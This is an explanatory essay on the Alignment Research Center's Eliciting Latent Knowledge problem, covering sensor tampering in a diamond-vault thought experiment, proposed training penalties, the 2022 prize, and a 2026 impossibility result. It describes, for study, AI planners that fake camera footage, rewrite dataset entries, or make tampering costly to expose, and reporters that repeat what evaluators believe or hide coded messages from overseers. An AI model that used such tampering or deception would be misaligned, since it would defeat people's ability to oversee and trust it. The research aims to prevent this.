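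People might instead use the extra sensor to train a reporter, by checking the sensor's readings before they answer questions about the diamond. The Alignment Research Center objects that a human simulator could then predict all the readings and give the answer a person would reach from the full set. The simulator might detect the extra sensor or infer its location from the owner's past behaviour. Doing all this need not take much more computation than simulating a person who sees one camera.

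### Sensors that nobody installed

The owner could also ask about sensors she never built. She would install sensors of random kinds in random places and train a model to predict each one's readings from its description. Then she could describe a camera behind the pedestal, or a thermometer inside it, and ask the model what that sensor would record. A fake would have to fool any sensor she thought to describe.

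But every sensor described in the training data was real. The Alignment Research Center worries about a model whose accurate picture of the vault includes no camera behind the pedestal. Given a description of such a camera, the model may infer that something odd has happened to the dataset and predict what the dataset would contain in that case. Training would not discourage this way of predicting, because it would give the right answer for every real sensor. Making the model assume that the camera exists, against strong evidence, could also produce strange predictions.

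The model's answer might also be correct but unhelpful. If the AI searches for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, it would also have tampered with the camera behind the pedestal, so a correct forecast of what that camera would show is a false picture. If tiny machines fake everything a sensor could detect, no sensor would reveal them.

Investigating after the event has a similar problem. Another AI might help the owner build an X-ray machine to show that the pedestal is empty, but it might also propose an "experiment" that tampers with a secure vault and produces alarming evidence. She could count the steps needed to expose a problem, assuming that revealing existing tampering is quicker than staging it. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an AI that makes its work harder to undo the longer it tampers, so that 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to expose.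 Exposing a 200-step job takes only 10 steps, but exposing a 3,100-step job takes 300, which is longer than staging a simple 200-step job in an untouched vault, so the most heavily tampered vault would look safest by this measure.

### Signed and time-stamped readings

Cryptography can make some fakes extremely difficult to produce. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check. Suppose the diamond contains a chip with such a key. The owner's equipment keeps sending the chip fresh random numbers, and the chip signs each number together with the time. A recording from yesterday fails the check because it contains signatures for yesterday's numbers, and a counterfeit diamond fails if it lacks the key.

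The signature proves that something holding the key answered, not that the diamond is on the pedestal. A robber might cut out the chip and leave it behind. If cutting destroys the chip, he might take the whole diamond and relay the numbers to it by radio. A relay over 3 kilometres adds at least 20 microseconds to each reply, so a precise enough clock could reveal it. But the clock is another sensor, and a chip that wipes its key when attacked must first detect the attack.

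A camera that signs its own frames can prove that nobody changed the footage afterward, but if there is a screen in front of the lens, the camera will sign accurate footage of the screen. Even if no attacker can forge a signature, the planner can look for a way to fake the scene before the frames are signed, or to tamper with the program that tells the owner whether the signature is valid.

### Christiano's case for hardening

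Christiano still took hardening seriously in a December 2022 piece for the Alignment Research Center, as a fallback in case nobody can tell honest plans from fakes by examining the predictor. He imagined many redundant sensors, along with scientific research and deliberate attacks to find out how they could fail. He argued that it would be bizarre for a human rebellion in the modern world to succeed without leaving a trace.

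The owner could have AI systems help design the sensors and look for their weaknesses. The contest would then be between AI systems that plan with a predictor nobody can interpret and all the other AI systems available to the defence, rather than between people and a far more capable machine. Training trustworthy helpers is itself difficult, but Christiano saw many promising options that researchers had not explored thoroughly.

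The defenders also only need to decide whether a particular record of actions and readings might be the result of tampering; they don't need a sensor that reliably detects a takeover. They can set a very low bar for suspicion and reject any plan that leaves something odd in the record that it could have avoided. This is easier than proving that a theft occurred, but some of the vault's best defences will look odd too and may be rejected. Christiano added that, besides watching closely for delegated tampering, people could ask friendly systems to defend the sensors.

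He called it very plausible that people and AI systems together could harden sensors enough, but thought the claim probably needed substantial further assumptions about the world.

### What counts as a reading

One of Christiano's two worries is that the owner thinks of a sensor reading as what the camera captured, whereas the predictor may have learned to forecast whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre. These were the same throughout training, so the training data fit both interpretations.

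If the reading is the final entry in the dataset, an AI that takes over the data centre can write that entry itself. It can also erase whatever the cameras recorded, including the robbery and the takeover. The AI no longer has to fake the output of each of the owner's 31 cameras, because one false entry is enough. Signatures would help only as long as the AI could not seize the chips that hold the keys or the program that checks the signatures. Christiano expected deeper ambiguities than this one, and he preferred methods that do not depend on such assumptions about how a model will generalise.

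Christiano's other worry is that even if hardening works, the most capable AI systems would still, in a strong sense, "want" to tamper with the sensors, and only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance. He described this concern as vague and allowed that careful study of the actual risks might ease it. But hardening doesn't stop the planner from favouring a good fake, so if the defence weakens for one night and a fake becomes the highest-scoring plan, the planner will choose it.

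### Tampering by accident and tampering on purpose

Christiano also considered a variant in which the sensors would only need to be robust enough that the vault could not fool them by accident. Protection against a determined attack would come from detecting plans that were "trying" to fool the sensors.

Suppose that one random plan in a million guards the diamond well and one in 10<sup>15</sup> fools the sensors. A planner that tests a billion random plans will find about a thousand good defences and has only a one-in-a-million chance of finding any plan that fools the sensors. A capable system, however, would use a proposer, a component that suggests promising plans, and a proposer that produces coherent actions tends to make both kinds of plan more likely. If it made each a million times more likely, nearly every proposal would guard the diamond, but a billion proposals would have about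 a 63% chance of including one that fools the sensors. The sensors would therefore need to be so hard to fool that only a proposer aiming specifically at tampering, rather than a generally competent one, would succeed.

The next step is to argue that such a proposer must be able to tell a tampering plan from an honest one, even if the predictor can't. This has some appeal, because a locksmith who keeps opening a very good safe presumably has some idea of what he is aiming at, though one who opens safes by chance may not know how he does it. If the proposer can tell the plans apart, the owner might be able to extract that information and use it to reject the tampering plan.

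Christiano regarded this step as the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast a good picture without distinguishing the mechanisms that produce it, a proposer might suggest plans that lead to a good picture without distinguishing them either. Suppose training rewards a proposer whenever the forecast footage looks good, and it learns to include a certain pattern of motor pulses because plans with that pattern score well. The pulses corrupt the camera's memory, but the proposer need not represent the camera at all. It has become very good at tampering, yet it may contain no separate signal that the footage is fake for the owner to read.

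He did not think the doubt settled the matter. The proposer may be able to distinguish two mechanisms even when the predictor cannot, and he could not easily adapt his best mathematical example of the problem for predictors to proposers. He also did not think the possibility of an AI building another agent to do the tampering refuted the approach, because that agent would have to tamper deliberately, and the same argument might apply to it.

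## Tampering defined by what happens to the diamond

Plan B might instead count as tampering because the diamond is much less likely to be there in the morning if the vault plays a recording than if it bolts the door. Anyone who defines tampering by its outcome has to specify whether that outcome is what the camera shows or what is on the pedestal.

### The outcome on camera

Suppose a plan counts as tampering only if the footage shows something wrong. Plan B then hardly ever tampers, because its footage shows the diamond 99.9% of the time. Plan A tampers more often, because its camera films an empty pedestal on 3% of nights. A robber who puts up his screen too slowly is tampering under this definition, but one who puts it up between two frames is not. More convincing fakes are therefore less likely to count as tampering, and the planner favours the most convincing ones.

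### The outcome in the room

Under a more serious definition, based on the real outcome, a plan tampers if the camera shows a diamond that is not there. The owner cares about the diamond, and the footage matters to her only as evidence. If she could score plans by the real outcome, she wouldn't need to know how they worked. Plan A would get 0.97 and plan B 0.40, so the planner would bolt the door.

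This definition also corrects the command filter's mistakes. If the robot arm slides a photograph in front of the lens and a burglar takes the diamond behind it, that counts as tampering, but the vault may still warm a foggy lens. The definition also covers the transistor attack, which nobody could have put on a list. Christiano and colleagues point out that people may be unable to follow how a theft happened but can easily understand that the diamond is not in the room.

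An outcome-based definition also allows honest plans that nobody understands. Christiano's group wants to distinguish people who are safe for reasons nobody understands from people who only look safe on camera, and this definition makes the same distinction. They also expect few borderline outcomes if things are going well, arguing that something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy. An owner might therefore lose little by rejecting every plan with an unclear outcome.

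### Where tampering and loss come apart

In each of these four cases, the camera shows a diamond in the morning.

| | Diamond still there | Diamond gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody interferes with the sensors** | The vault bolts the door and the burglar gives up | A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames |
| **Someone interferes with the sensors** | A robber rigs the camera but never steals the diamond | The vault plays yesterday's footage during a burglary |

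The bolted door and the recording are easy cases because a ban on touching the sensors gives the same result for both as a definition based on what actually happens to the diamond. For the other two cases, the ban and the definition give different results.

Swapping the diamond for a fake leaves the camera alone, so "sensor tampering" is a loose name for it. The owner would probably accept the name anyway, because her diamond is gone and she can't tell from the footage. The Alignment Research Center likewise wants to catch both fake diamonds and doctored cameras.

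The rigged camera is a harder case for the real-outcome definition. Rigging it settles what the owner will see before anyone can say whether the robber will go through with the theft. If someone then deters him, the definition implies that he never tampered. Plan B has the same problem, because over five burglary nights it would count as tampering on about three and as harmless on the other two, even though the vault does exactly the same thing each night.

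Some plans in *Is ELK enough?* feed every sensor false readings. These plans can end with the diamond stolen or untouched, so the true answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" varies from plan to plan, but the true answer to "Have the sensors been tampered with?" is yes for all of them.

The owner could repair the definition by saying that a plan tampers if it makes a false picture likely enough. Plan B would then count as tampering every night, because it has about a 60% chance of showing a diamond that is gone. But suppose another plan bolts the door and also plays the recording. The diamond is there in the morning 97% of the time, just as under plan A, so the chance of a false picture is only about 3%. The planner prefers this plan to plan A because its footage looks right 99.9% of the time. The owner should prefer plan A, because she would see a theft on camera and could call the police,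 while the recording would hide the theft.

A threshold of 1% would catch this plan, which a threshold of 5% would miss, but it would also count some accidents as tampering. Suppose a worn-out camera freezes on a quarter of nights and burglars independently succeed on 8%. The owner then gets a false picture on 2% of nights, although nobody has tampered with the camera. She would want to know about both problems, but she would respond to the accident by replacing the camera and to the plan by distrusting the vault.

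### When the end state doesn't settle what happened

In each case so far, it has been clear whether the diamond was there. If a replica that matches the diamond down to the last atom takes its place, there may be no clear answer.

Let *s* be the arrangement of everything in the vault in the morning, and let *o* be the footage. A definition based on the end state is a rule *D*(*s*, *o*) that returns "tampering" or "no tampering". Suppose nobody touches the diamond one night, and the result is some *s* and *o*. If a robber instead takes the diamond between two frames, leaves an exact replica and disturbs nothing else, the result is the same *s* and *o*. The rule must give both nights the same verdict, so if the owner thinks only one of them involved a theft, the rule is wrong about one of them.

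She might widen *s* to include the robber's bag, which now holds a second diamond. But a robber could also copy the diamond, put the original back and leave with the copy. In both cases, one diamond is on the pedestal and an identical one is in the bag, yet he has stolen her diamond in only one case, because which stone is hers depends on the stones' past. The difference may have left traces elsewhere, perhaps in the robber's memory, but a rule that relied on those traces to establish where each stone had been would be a rule about history.

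A question about the past can be clearer than one about the present. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece, it is easier to agree that something happened to the chair than on whether it is still the same one. If an AI makes a strawberry from scratch, more facts about the atoms on the plate wouldn't help, because people have no settled rule for which arrangements count as a strawberry.

### Why ARC traces the history back

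Christiano and colleagues therefore focus mainly on the causal history behind a reassuring picture. They contrast this with approaches that would learn to classify particular patterns of atoms as strawberries. Such a classifier would have to classify objects unlike any that people have judged, and a planner rewarded for satisfying the classifier could search for objects that it misclassifies. An ordinary strawberry's history, by contrast, leads back to a plant that people can judge with confidence.

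The history also includes the work needed to make a fake, which the end result conceals. A moving picture that replaces a person could show almost anything, and it shows an ordinary day only because someone took care to make it do so.

When the owner asks about history, the AI doesn't need to give a full account of what happened. If a technology unknown to people caused the chair's appearance, Christiano and colleagues would accept an AI that attributed it to chance or to something beyond human understanding. But the AI must not claim that the chair looks the same because nobody touched it.

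This definition began as an informal way to decide which failures should count against a proposed training method. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 follow-up, Christiano said it had since become the core of the group's approach to ELK. The center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, published a week later, looks for the "reason" behind correlations in a model's output. Its example is a simple simulated grid, but according to the post, the same ideas would apply to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

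A definition based on the diamond's history can also give a false alarm. If a jeweller takes the diamond out between two frames, cleans it and puts it back, the owner still has her diamond, but something has happened to it. She might want to hear about the visit, though she would hardly call it a theft. Here the real outcome matches her concerns better than the history does.

### Nobody can label the cases that matter

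Even when what happened to the diamond is unambiguous, the owner may have no way to find out. To train a model to recognise tampering by its outcome, someone must label examples with what really happened. The planner compares the forecasts of many plans and runs only one, so most plans never have a real outcome to check. When the vault does run a plan, people label the result from the evidence they have, which doesn't reveal a successful fake. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people can't produce reliable training data for these situations because they would often label them incorrectly.

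Suppose raters label 10,000 clips, and 20 of these contain fakes that fool them. A model that predicts what the raters would say matches all 10,000 labels, while one that always gives the correct answer matches 9,980, so training favours the first. Telling the raters to skip clips they are unsure about would not remove these 20, because the raters are sure about them. Even if the owner removed exactly those clips, both models would match every remaining label, so the data would not favour the correct one.

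Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about reducing wrong labels. They suggest penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how the raters might be mistaken. If a reporter could learn from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They worry more about the case in which every label is right and both models still fit the labels.

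The owner can get true labels for some hard cases by staging them. She has a trusted person rig the camera and remove the diamond, then asks that person, rather than the people watching, to label the clip. Christiano and colleagues agree that true labels for clips that fool the watchers would favour an honest reporter. However, the method covers only tricks that the trusted person understands. If that person carried out the transistor attack, they would probably do so by chance and not know that the footage was false, so their label would be wrong too.

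This objection limits how an owner can use the definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong, just as police can know what murder is and still fail to solve one. If the predictor has computed where the diamond is, the owner might also get the real outcome from the predictor instead of from human labels.

### Whether an exact replica does any harm

A defender of the real-outcome definition can argue that it doesn't need to count swapping the diamond for an exact replica as tampering. If no test can distinguish the replica from the original, it looks as good, lasts as long and should sell for the same price, so the owner has lost nothing she could ever notice. This reply succeeds if the owner only wants a diamond of that quality.

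Defining tampering by what happens to the diamond is less convincing if the diamond's history is part of its value. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the follow-up, sketched a heist in which a thief copies a diamond and forges evidence that he swapped his copy for the original in the owner's vault and that the owner covered up the swap. He then persuades the public that he holds the real diamond and sells his copy for a fortune. The original never leaves the vault, and the cameras show it accurately. If nobody believes that it is genuine, the owner may still lose much of what it was worth, because buyers pay partly for a diamond's history. A definition that considers only whether the diamond is still on its pedestal would not count this as tampering.

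The reply fails altogether for people. If someone kidnaps a woman and leaves a perfect duplicate in her home, the cameras show a healthy person and a medical examination finds nothing unusual, but the woman is locked in a cellar. A definition could also require the original to be safe, but it would then have to identify her by her history, since the two people are otherwise identical. The case would be borderline if the kidnapper had destroyed her while copying her, because some people might argue that the duplicate was still the same person, but there is no such doubt while she is alive in the cellar.

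In the follow-up, Christiano suggested that one could plausibly define an action as "not stealing the diamond" if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason. He added that "we ultimately don't care about the semantics", because the group's real concern is situations in which people appear to be safe, so he doesn't have to prove that a replica is a different diamond. The owner may decide that a replica of the diamond is good enough for her, but she can't decide on behalf of the woman in the cellar that a replica is good enough.

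## Asking the predictor what it knows

The owner might not need a definition of tampering if she could question the predictor in plain English about the diamond and the camera. Christiano and colleagues took this approach in 2021. They relied on the ordinary meaning of words like "tampering" and asked how to train a reporter that uses them as people do.

According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a capable model can be expected to understand the questions. It would only need to predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. But a model that can predict people this well can also answer every question by predicting what people will think, and its answers may then have little to do with what is happening in the vault.

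### Two ways to answer the same question

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages: it first infers what is happening, then produces a video. The reporter is a second output attached after the first stage. The developers could get easy cases for training the reporter by letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything the AI does and any tampering is obvious.

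To find out what the reporter might learn from these cases, the group uses its simplified predictor, the Bayes net, and assumes that people also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, with whatever occupies that point as its value.

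A direct translator works out the person's variables from the predictor's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space until it finds it, then checks whether the diamond is in the vault, in the robber's pack or further away. A human simulator takes only the early footage, the plan and the forecast footage from the predictor. It applies the person's reasoning to these and reports what she would conclude.

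| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bolt holds and the diamond stays put | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A burglar carries the diamond out in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A screen goes up slowly enough to see, and the diamond goes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A perfect recording hides a theft | None, because nobody can tell | Gone | Safe |

Only the first three rows can appear in the training data, and both reporters get them all right. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and under their worst-case standard that is enough to reject this way of training. If training finds a human simulator, the reporter doesn't help the owner, because a plan that fools her will also get a good answer from the reporter.

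### Labels from someone who knows more

Labels from a trusted operator who stages the tampering herself would expose this human simulator. In the example of the camera with a hundred software flaws, the operator exploits flaw 9, and a reporter that imitates the observer misses it. That reporter answers "safe", which her label marks as wrong, while the direct translator answers "gone".

Another dishonest reporter does as well as the direct translator. It imitates a more patient observer, who knows no more than the operator but checks all hundred flaws and finds number 9. Working through everything a person might think of would take far too much computation for any reporter. But a reporter that does as much of this as it can should miss only the tricks that the predictor also misses, and the direct translator gets those wrong too. Christiano and colleagues conclude that no clip in the training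 data favours the direct translator. The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault finds the transistor attack, because the patient observer doesn't know the physics behind it.

Perhaps, then, people should learn the physics. AI assistants trained through debate or amplification might run experiments, explain the results and help the operator stage attacks she could never have devised alone. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest, but object to how much computation the approach could need. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a model, each reducing its error. Gradient descent may pick up some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than anything resembling science. As an example, they compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins,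 with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could take far more computation to train.

ARC's rule allows a method only a little extra computation, so the budget may run out before people understand what the predictor does. The developers might then get a reporter that imitates the best-informed people their budget can produce, and it would miss any attack those people couldn't follow. This objection is weaker if the owner is willing to pay many times the cost of the vault.

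### A model with no diamond in it

If gradient descent learns so efficiently, people might be able to use what it learns. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, developers search for the change to people's model of the world that would let people forecast the footage best. People then use the improved model to operate the vault and label the clips.

The model that predicts best may have no concept of a diamond. A model's ontology is the set of basic concepts it uses to describe the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when those concepts don't match people's. The developers hope for a change that improves people's understanding of transistors and keeps the concepts "diamond" and "robber" intact. In the worst case, the change that gives the best forecasts removes both concepts. Someone who adopted the new model could forecast the video very accurately but would have no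 way to say whether the diamond was in the room.

The standard illustration of a mismatch between human and AI concepts is a person who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but doubt that real mismatches will be so neat. An AI might also work at a higher level than people do, and forecast events from unfamiliar principles of sociology that don't involve any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's computation don't correspond to any concept people would recognise. Researchers could recognise some structures in the language models of 2021 but not many others, and nobody knew whether the rest would turn out to be familiar concepts.

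Translation may still be possible despite a mismatch. The group compares the task to receiving the program that runs our universe from the aliens who simulate it. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules unaided, but with the program they might match its variables to everyday things in a few years. The right match might seem obvious once they found it. A training method, however, needs a rule for recognising the right match in any model. If the developers only search for a match that gives correct answers to the labelled questions, they may get the human simulator again.

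Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding this match ontology identification. They were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, because they also expected trouble from predictors that learn or plan as part of making a forecast.

### Penalties on the reporter

Since better labels didn't separate the two reporters, the group turned to what happens inside them. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

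loss on the labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters have a loss of zero, training prefers the one with the smaller penalty. The developers therefore need a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

A penalty on complexity can favor a human simulator over a direct translator, even though the simulator must contain a person's whole model of the world and the translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. This is because the translator can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the person. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker and collide. A direct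 translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so objects with a hundred times as many cells need about a hundred times as much storage. The rules people use to reason about the objects grow much more slowly, so the human simulator can be the simpler reporter once the objects are large enough.

A penalty on computing time is somewhat more promising. If the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, the direct translator may take longer to search them than the simulator takes to simulate a person. But a simulator that tries hard at difficult inferences also slows down, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. The group couldn't rule out a set of training questions that would make the direct translator faster, and left the idea open. The questions would have to be hard for the simulator but not for the direct translator, and some hard questions, such as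 decoding an encrypted message, might defeat both.

A reporter that relies on the finished video, which the predictor computes last, is also suspicious. The developers could penalise a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it uses. Suppose a robber hides his theft behind a screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show on camera.

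This penalty fails if a robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal. Suppose, for example, that the predictor computes the rigging at step 10, the diamond's fate at step 60 and the final footage at step 100. The direct translator can answer at step 60 and a simple human simulator at step 100. A third reporter stops as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. It answers "safe" at step 10, because the rigging already ensures that nobody will see anything wrong. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training without producing a wrong answer, training may select it.

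Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor and would produce gibberish with another, whereas a human simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with many. But a dishonest reporter could check whether it is attached to the predictor it was trained with, and produce gibberish if it isn't. It would have to memorise the predictor to do this, which takes little space if the predictor is very large but follows simple rules, as in the Game of Life.

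### Comparing answers across cases

A human simulator treats each clip separately, so its answers may each look reasonable but form an odd pattern. For example, people take the repeated memory access to mean a 1% chance of tampering, while the predictor assigns a 49% chance. If the vault also has a 1% chance of really saving the diamond, the camera will show the diamond about 50% of the time, although people would have expected about 2%.

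The human simulator has to explain all these reassuring pictures as a person would. A person would think tampering and a real rescue equally likely, and either one is enough to explain a picture. The simulator therefore reports each for about half of the pictures that show the diamond, and almost never reports both.

| Reported chances, given the memory access | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
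|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | About 25% | About 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |

Tampering and rescue rarely appear together here because of the way a person reasons backwards from a picture, not because of anything in the vault. A penalty on such patterns would therefore favour the direct translator.

But a dishonest reporter could learn to hide the pattern by taking the simulator's answers and adjusting any pairs that would seem suspicious together. To do this, it has to find where people's expectations are wrong, and the straightforward way is to run the predictor many times. A model slightly better than the person's might reveal the same mistakes with much less computation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person's model with *N* variables, an intermediate model with 2*N* and a predictor with 10<sup>12</sup>*N*. If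 computation is proportional to the number of variables, a million runs of the intermediate model take one 500,000th as much computation as a single run of the predictor.

The group suspects that there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. But they call their argument far from conclusive, and they think some consistency check might still greatly reduce the computation needed to answer honestly.

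### The prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the center had listed. The center then published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

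Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. Two forecasts can have identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and taken it in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, but a direct translator won't, so its answers should vary more.

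A reporter can earn this reward by randomising. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the histories that a person would consider possible, given the footage. If people think that 2% of reassuring clips hide a theft, the reporter answers "gone" for about 20 in every 1,000 such clips, regardless of which diamonds are missing. The Alignment Research Center gave the best proposals of this kind an honourable mention.

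The largest group of prizewinners asked for answers that were useful as well as varied. A second AI would use the reporter's answers in some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would earn a reward for helping. But the reporter might send the second AI messages in code, using "the diamond is safe" to mean one thing and "the diamond remains safe" to mean another. If the developers allow only "yes" and "no", it can still hide the code in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as questions about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The developers could ban irrelevant questions, but they can't tell from footage that might be fake whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could also use its answer to that question as part of the code.

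Another prizewinning proposal used the robberies in which a screen goes up faster each time. The world hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "safe". The developers could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. However, a predictor might store information as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely change its internal state but greatly change the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

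Another group proposed training reporters for a series of predictors, each slightly better than the last. The first predictor might be so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer, and each later step might be too small to make switching to human simulation worthwhile. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because that requires only small changes. It replies that a predictor might add an entirely new way of forecasting alongside the old one. From the start, a direct translator for the new method could be a large addition, bigger than a human simulator. The finished reporter might then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate people for the rest.

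Christiano and colleagues wrote that if they had to manage a powerful AI before the problem was solved, they would train a range of reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A single direct translator among the reporters could then be enough to catch tampering. The method would fail if all the reporters were human simulators, and it would produce false alarms if training had rewarded any of them for alarming answers.

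### Signs that a model knows better

Under ARC's standard, a wrong answer counts as a failure only if the model "knows" a better one. Christiano and colleagues leave the final decision to human judgement, but they list features that together would be strong evidence of knowledge:

- The question is plainly about some fact in the world, both in this case and in the relevant training cases.
- The model's answer and the better answer are very different.
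- The fact has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people talk about the fact, and would answer correctly where people could check, if that lowered its loss.
- The fact matters to the model's original task, so the best output depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model does better at its task because of this.
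- In this particular case, that feature gives the model a much better result than it would have had if its stated answer were the right one.

They don't treat these as necessary conditions, and they allow that something might have all of them without really knowing.

Under plan B, a reporter that says the camera is showing the room fits every item on the list, because the same forecast would have been inaccurate if the camera had been live. A reporter that says the diamond is on the pedestal when it is gone is a weaker example of a model that knows better. It lacks the last feature, since the recording looks the same whether or not the diamond is there. This leaves open whether a predictor always represents the fakery itself.

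### A proof about correct feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaces the informal list with formal definitions. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. An agent's answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes, he is being honest but not truthful.

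Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide in suitable environments if an agent is capable enough and observes enough to determine the truth. Developers who reward correct answers are then rewarding honest ones too. The problem is with questions the developers can't check. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and makes no mistakes in training. An agent can match her labels perfectly either by judging the code or by predicting what she will say. The two methods will give different answers later, when the agent sees a fault too subtle for her to find.

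The paper has two main results about such evaluators. The first is that if an evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that scores as well as possible must be dishonest, because it has to repeat her mistakes. Her mistakes are predictable in this sense if the agent's best guess about her verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If raters mislabel 1% of clips at random, the truth is still the best guess about what they will say.

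The second result, the impossibility theorem, applies even when the evaluator is perfect throughout training. It assumes that:

- the training score depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in any training situation, but does make one in some other situation;
- the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that answer optimally in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

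Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares two ways of scoring an answer. *U* gives 1 point for the answer most likely to be true, and *V* gives 1 point for the answer the evaluator would give. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers earn the most points under both. An agent that maximises *V* in every possible situation therefore also maximises *U* throughout training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. But when the evaluator is wrong, the agent repeats her wrong answer and scores 0 under *U*. In the vault example, this agent is the human simulator, and the evaluator is wrong because she believes a perfect recording.

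Developers therefore can't infer that a reporter is honest from the fact that it matched every label, even if every label was right. The scoring rules that statisticians use to reward forecasters for stating their real beliefs don't solve this problem, because, as Friedl and colleagues point out, they require the true outcome, which the developers don't have. A reporter must also stay honest after training, when it no longer receives rewards for honest answers.

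The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It establishes that a strategy may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the strategy is indifferent, so it doesn't cover a strategy that penalises human simulators more heavily than honest reporters, or ordinary gradient descent if the developers have good grounds for thinking that it favours honesty.

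Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. This rules out ontology mismatch, so the proof shows that correct labels can fail to single out the direct translator even when people and the AI use the same concepts. But mismatch is what made direct translation difficult in the 2021 counterexamples. If the predictor, like the owner, has a variable for the diamond's whereabouts, a direct translator only has to look it up, and a simple penalty on complexity might well select it. The paper doesn't rule out such methods, and Friedl and colleagues would like to see training feedback based on a model's internal computation.

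The direct translator and the human simulator can give the same answers to every question that people can check, so a loss based on answers alone can't separate them, even though they reach those answers differently. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about comparing the reasons why each reporter's answers are consistent with one another, though they admitted this approach was vague. ARC later looked for this kind of reason in the predictor's own forecasts.

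## Tampering defined by why the picture looks right

A camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there, or because someone has arranged for the camera to show one. Under the definition ARC based on this difference in 2022, a plan tampers if, according to the predictor, the picture will look right for a reason other than the usual one. The definition doesn't depend on which devices the plan touches, and in principle the owner can apply it without finding out whether the diamond is still there.

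### From reasons for consistency to the normal reason

The idea comes from the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, who were concerned with both how a reassuring picture came about and why a reporter's answers are consistent.

If a diamond is in the room ten minutes from now, people expect that it will probably still be there a minute later. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor models the diamond as staying in place from one minute to the next, and the translator reports what is in that model. A human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator generates an account that would make sense to a person watching the footage.

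The group roughly thought of a reason as a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check that the answers agree. There may be a shorter way if one neuron in the model represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a large weight connects them. Anyone who finds that connection can see why the two answers usually match without running the rest of the model.

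Developers could then search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer reporters whose consistency comes from facts about the predictor. This might be hard for a dishonest reporter to fake, because even if its answers were consistent, the consistency would often come from its own calculation of what training rewards.

Over the next year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved almost entirely to this approach. Christiano described the resulting joint work with Xu in a November 2022 post, where he asks why so many of the predictor's forecasts show the diamond staying in place.

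### The definition step by step

The test has five steps:

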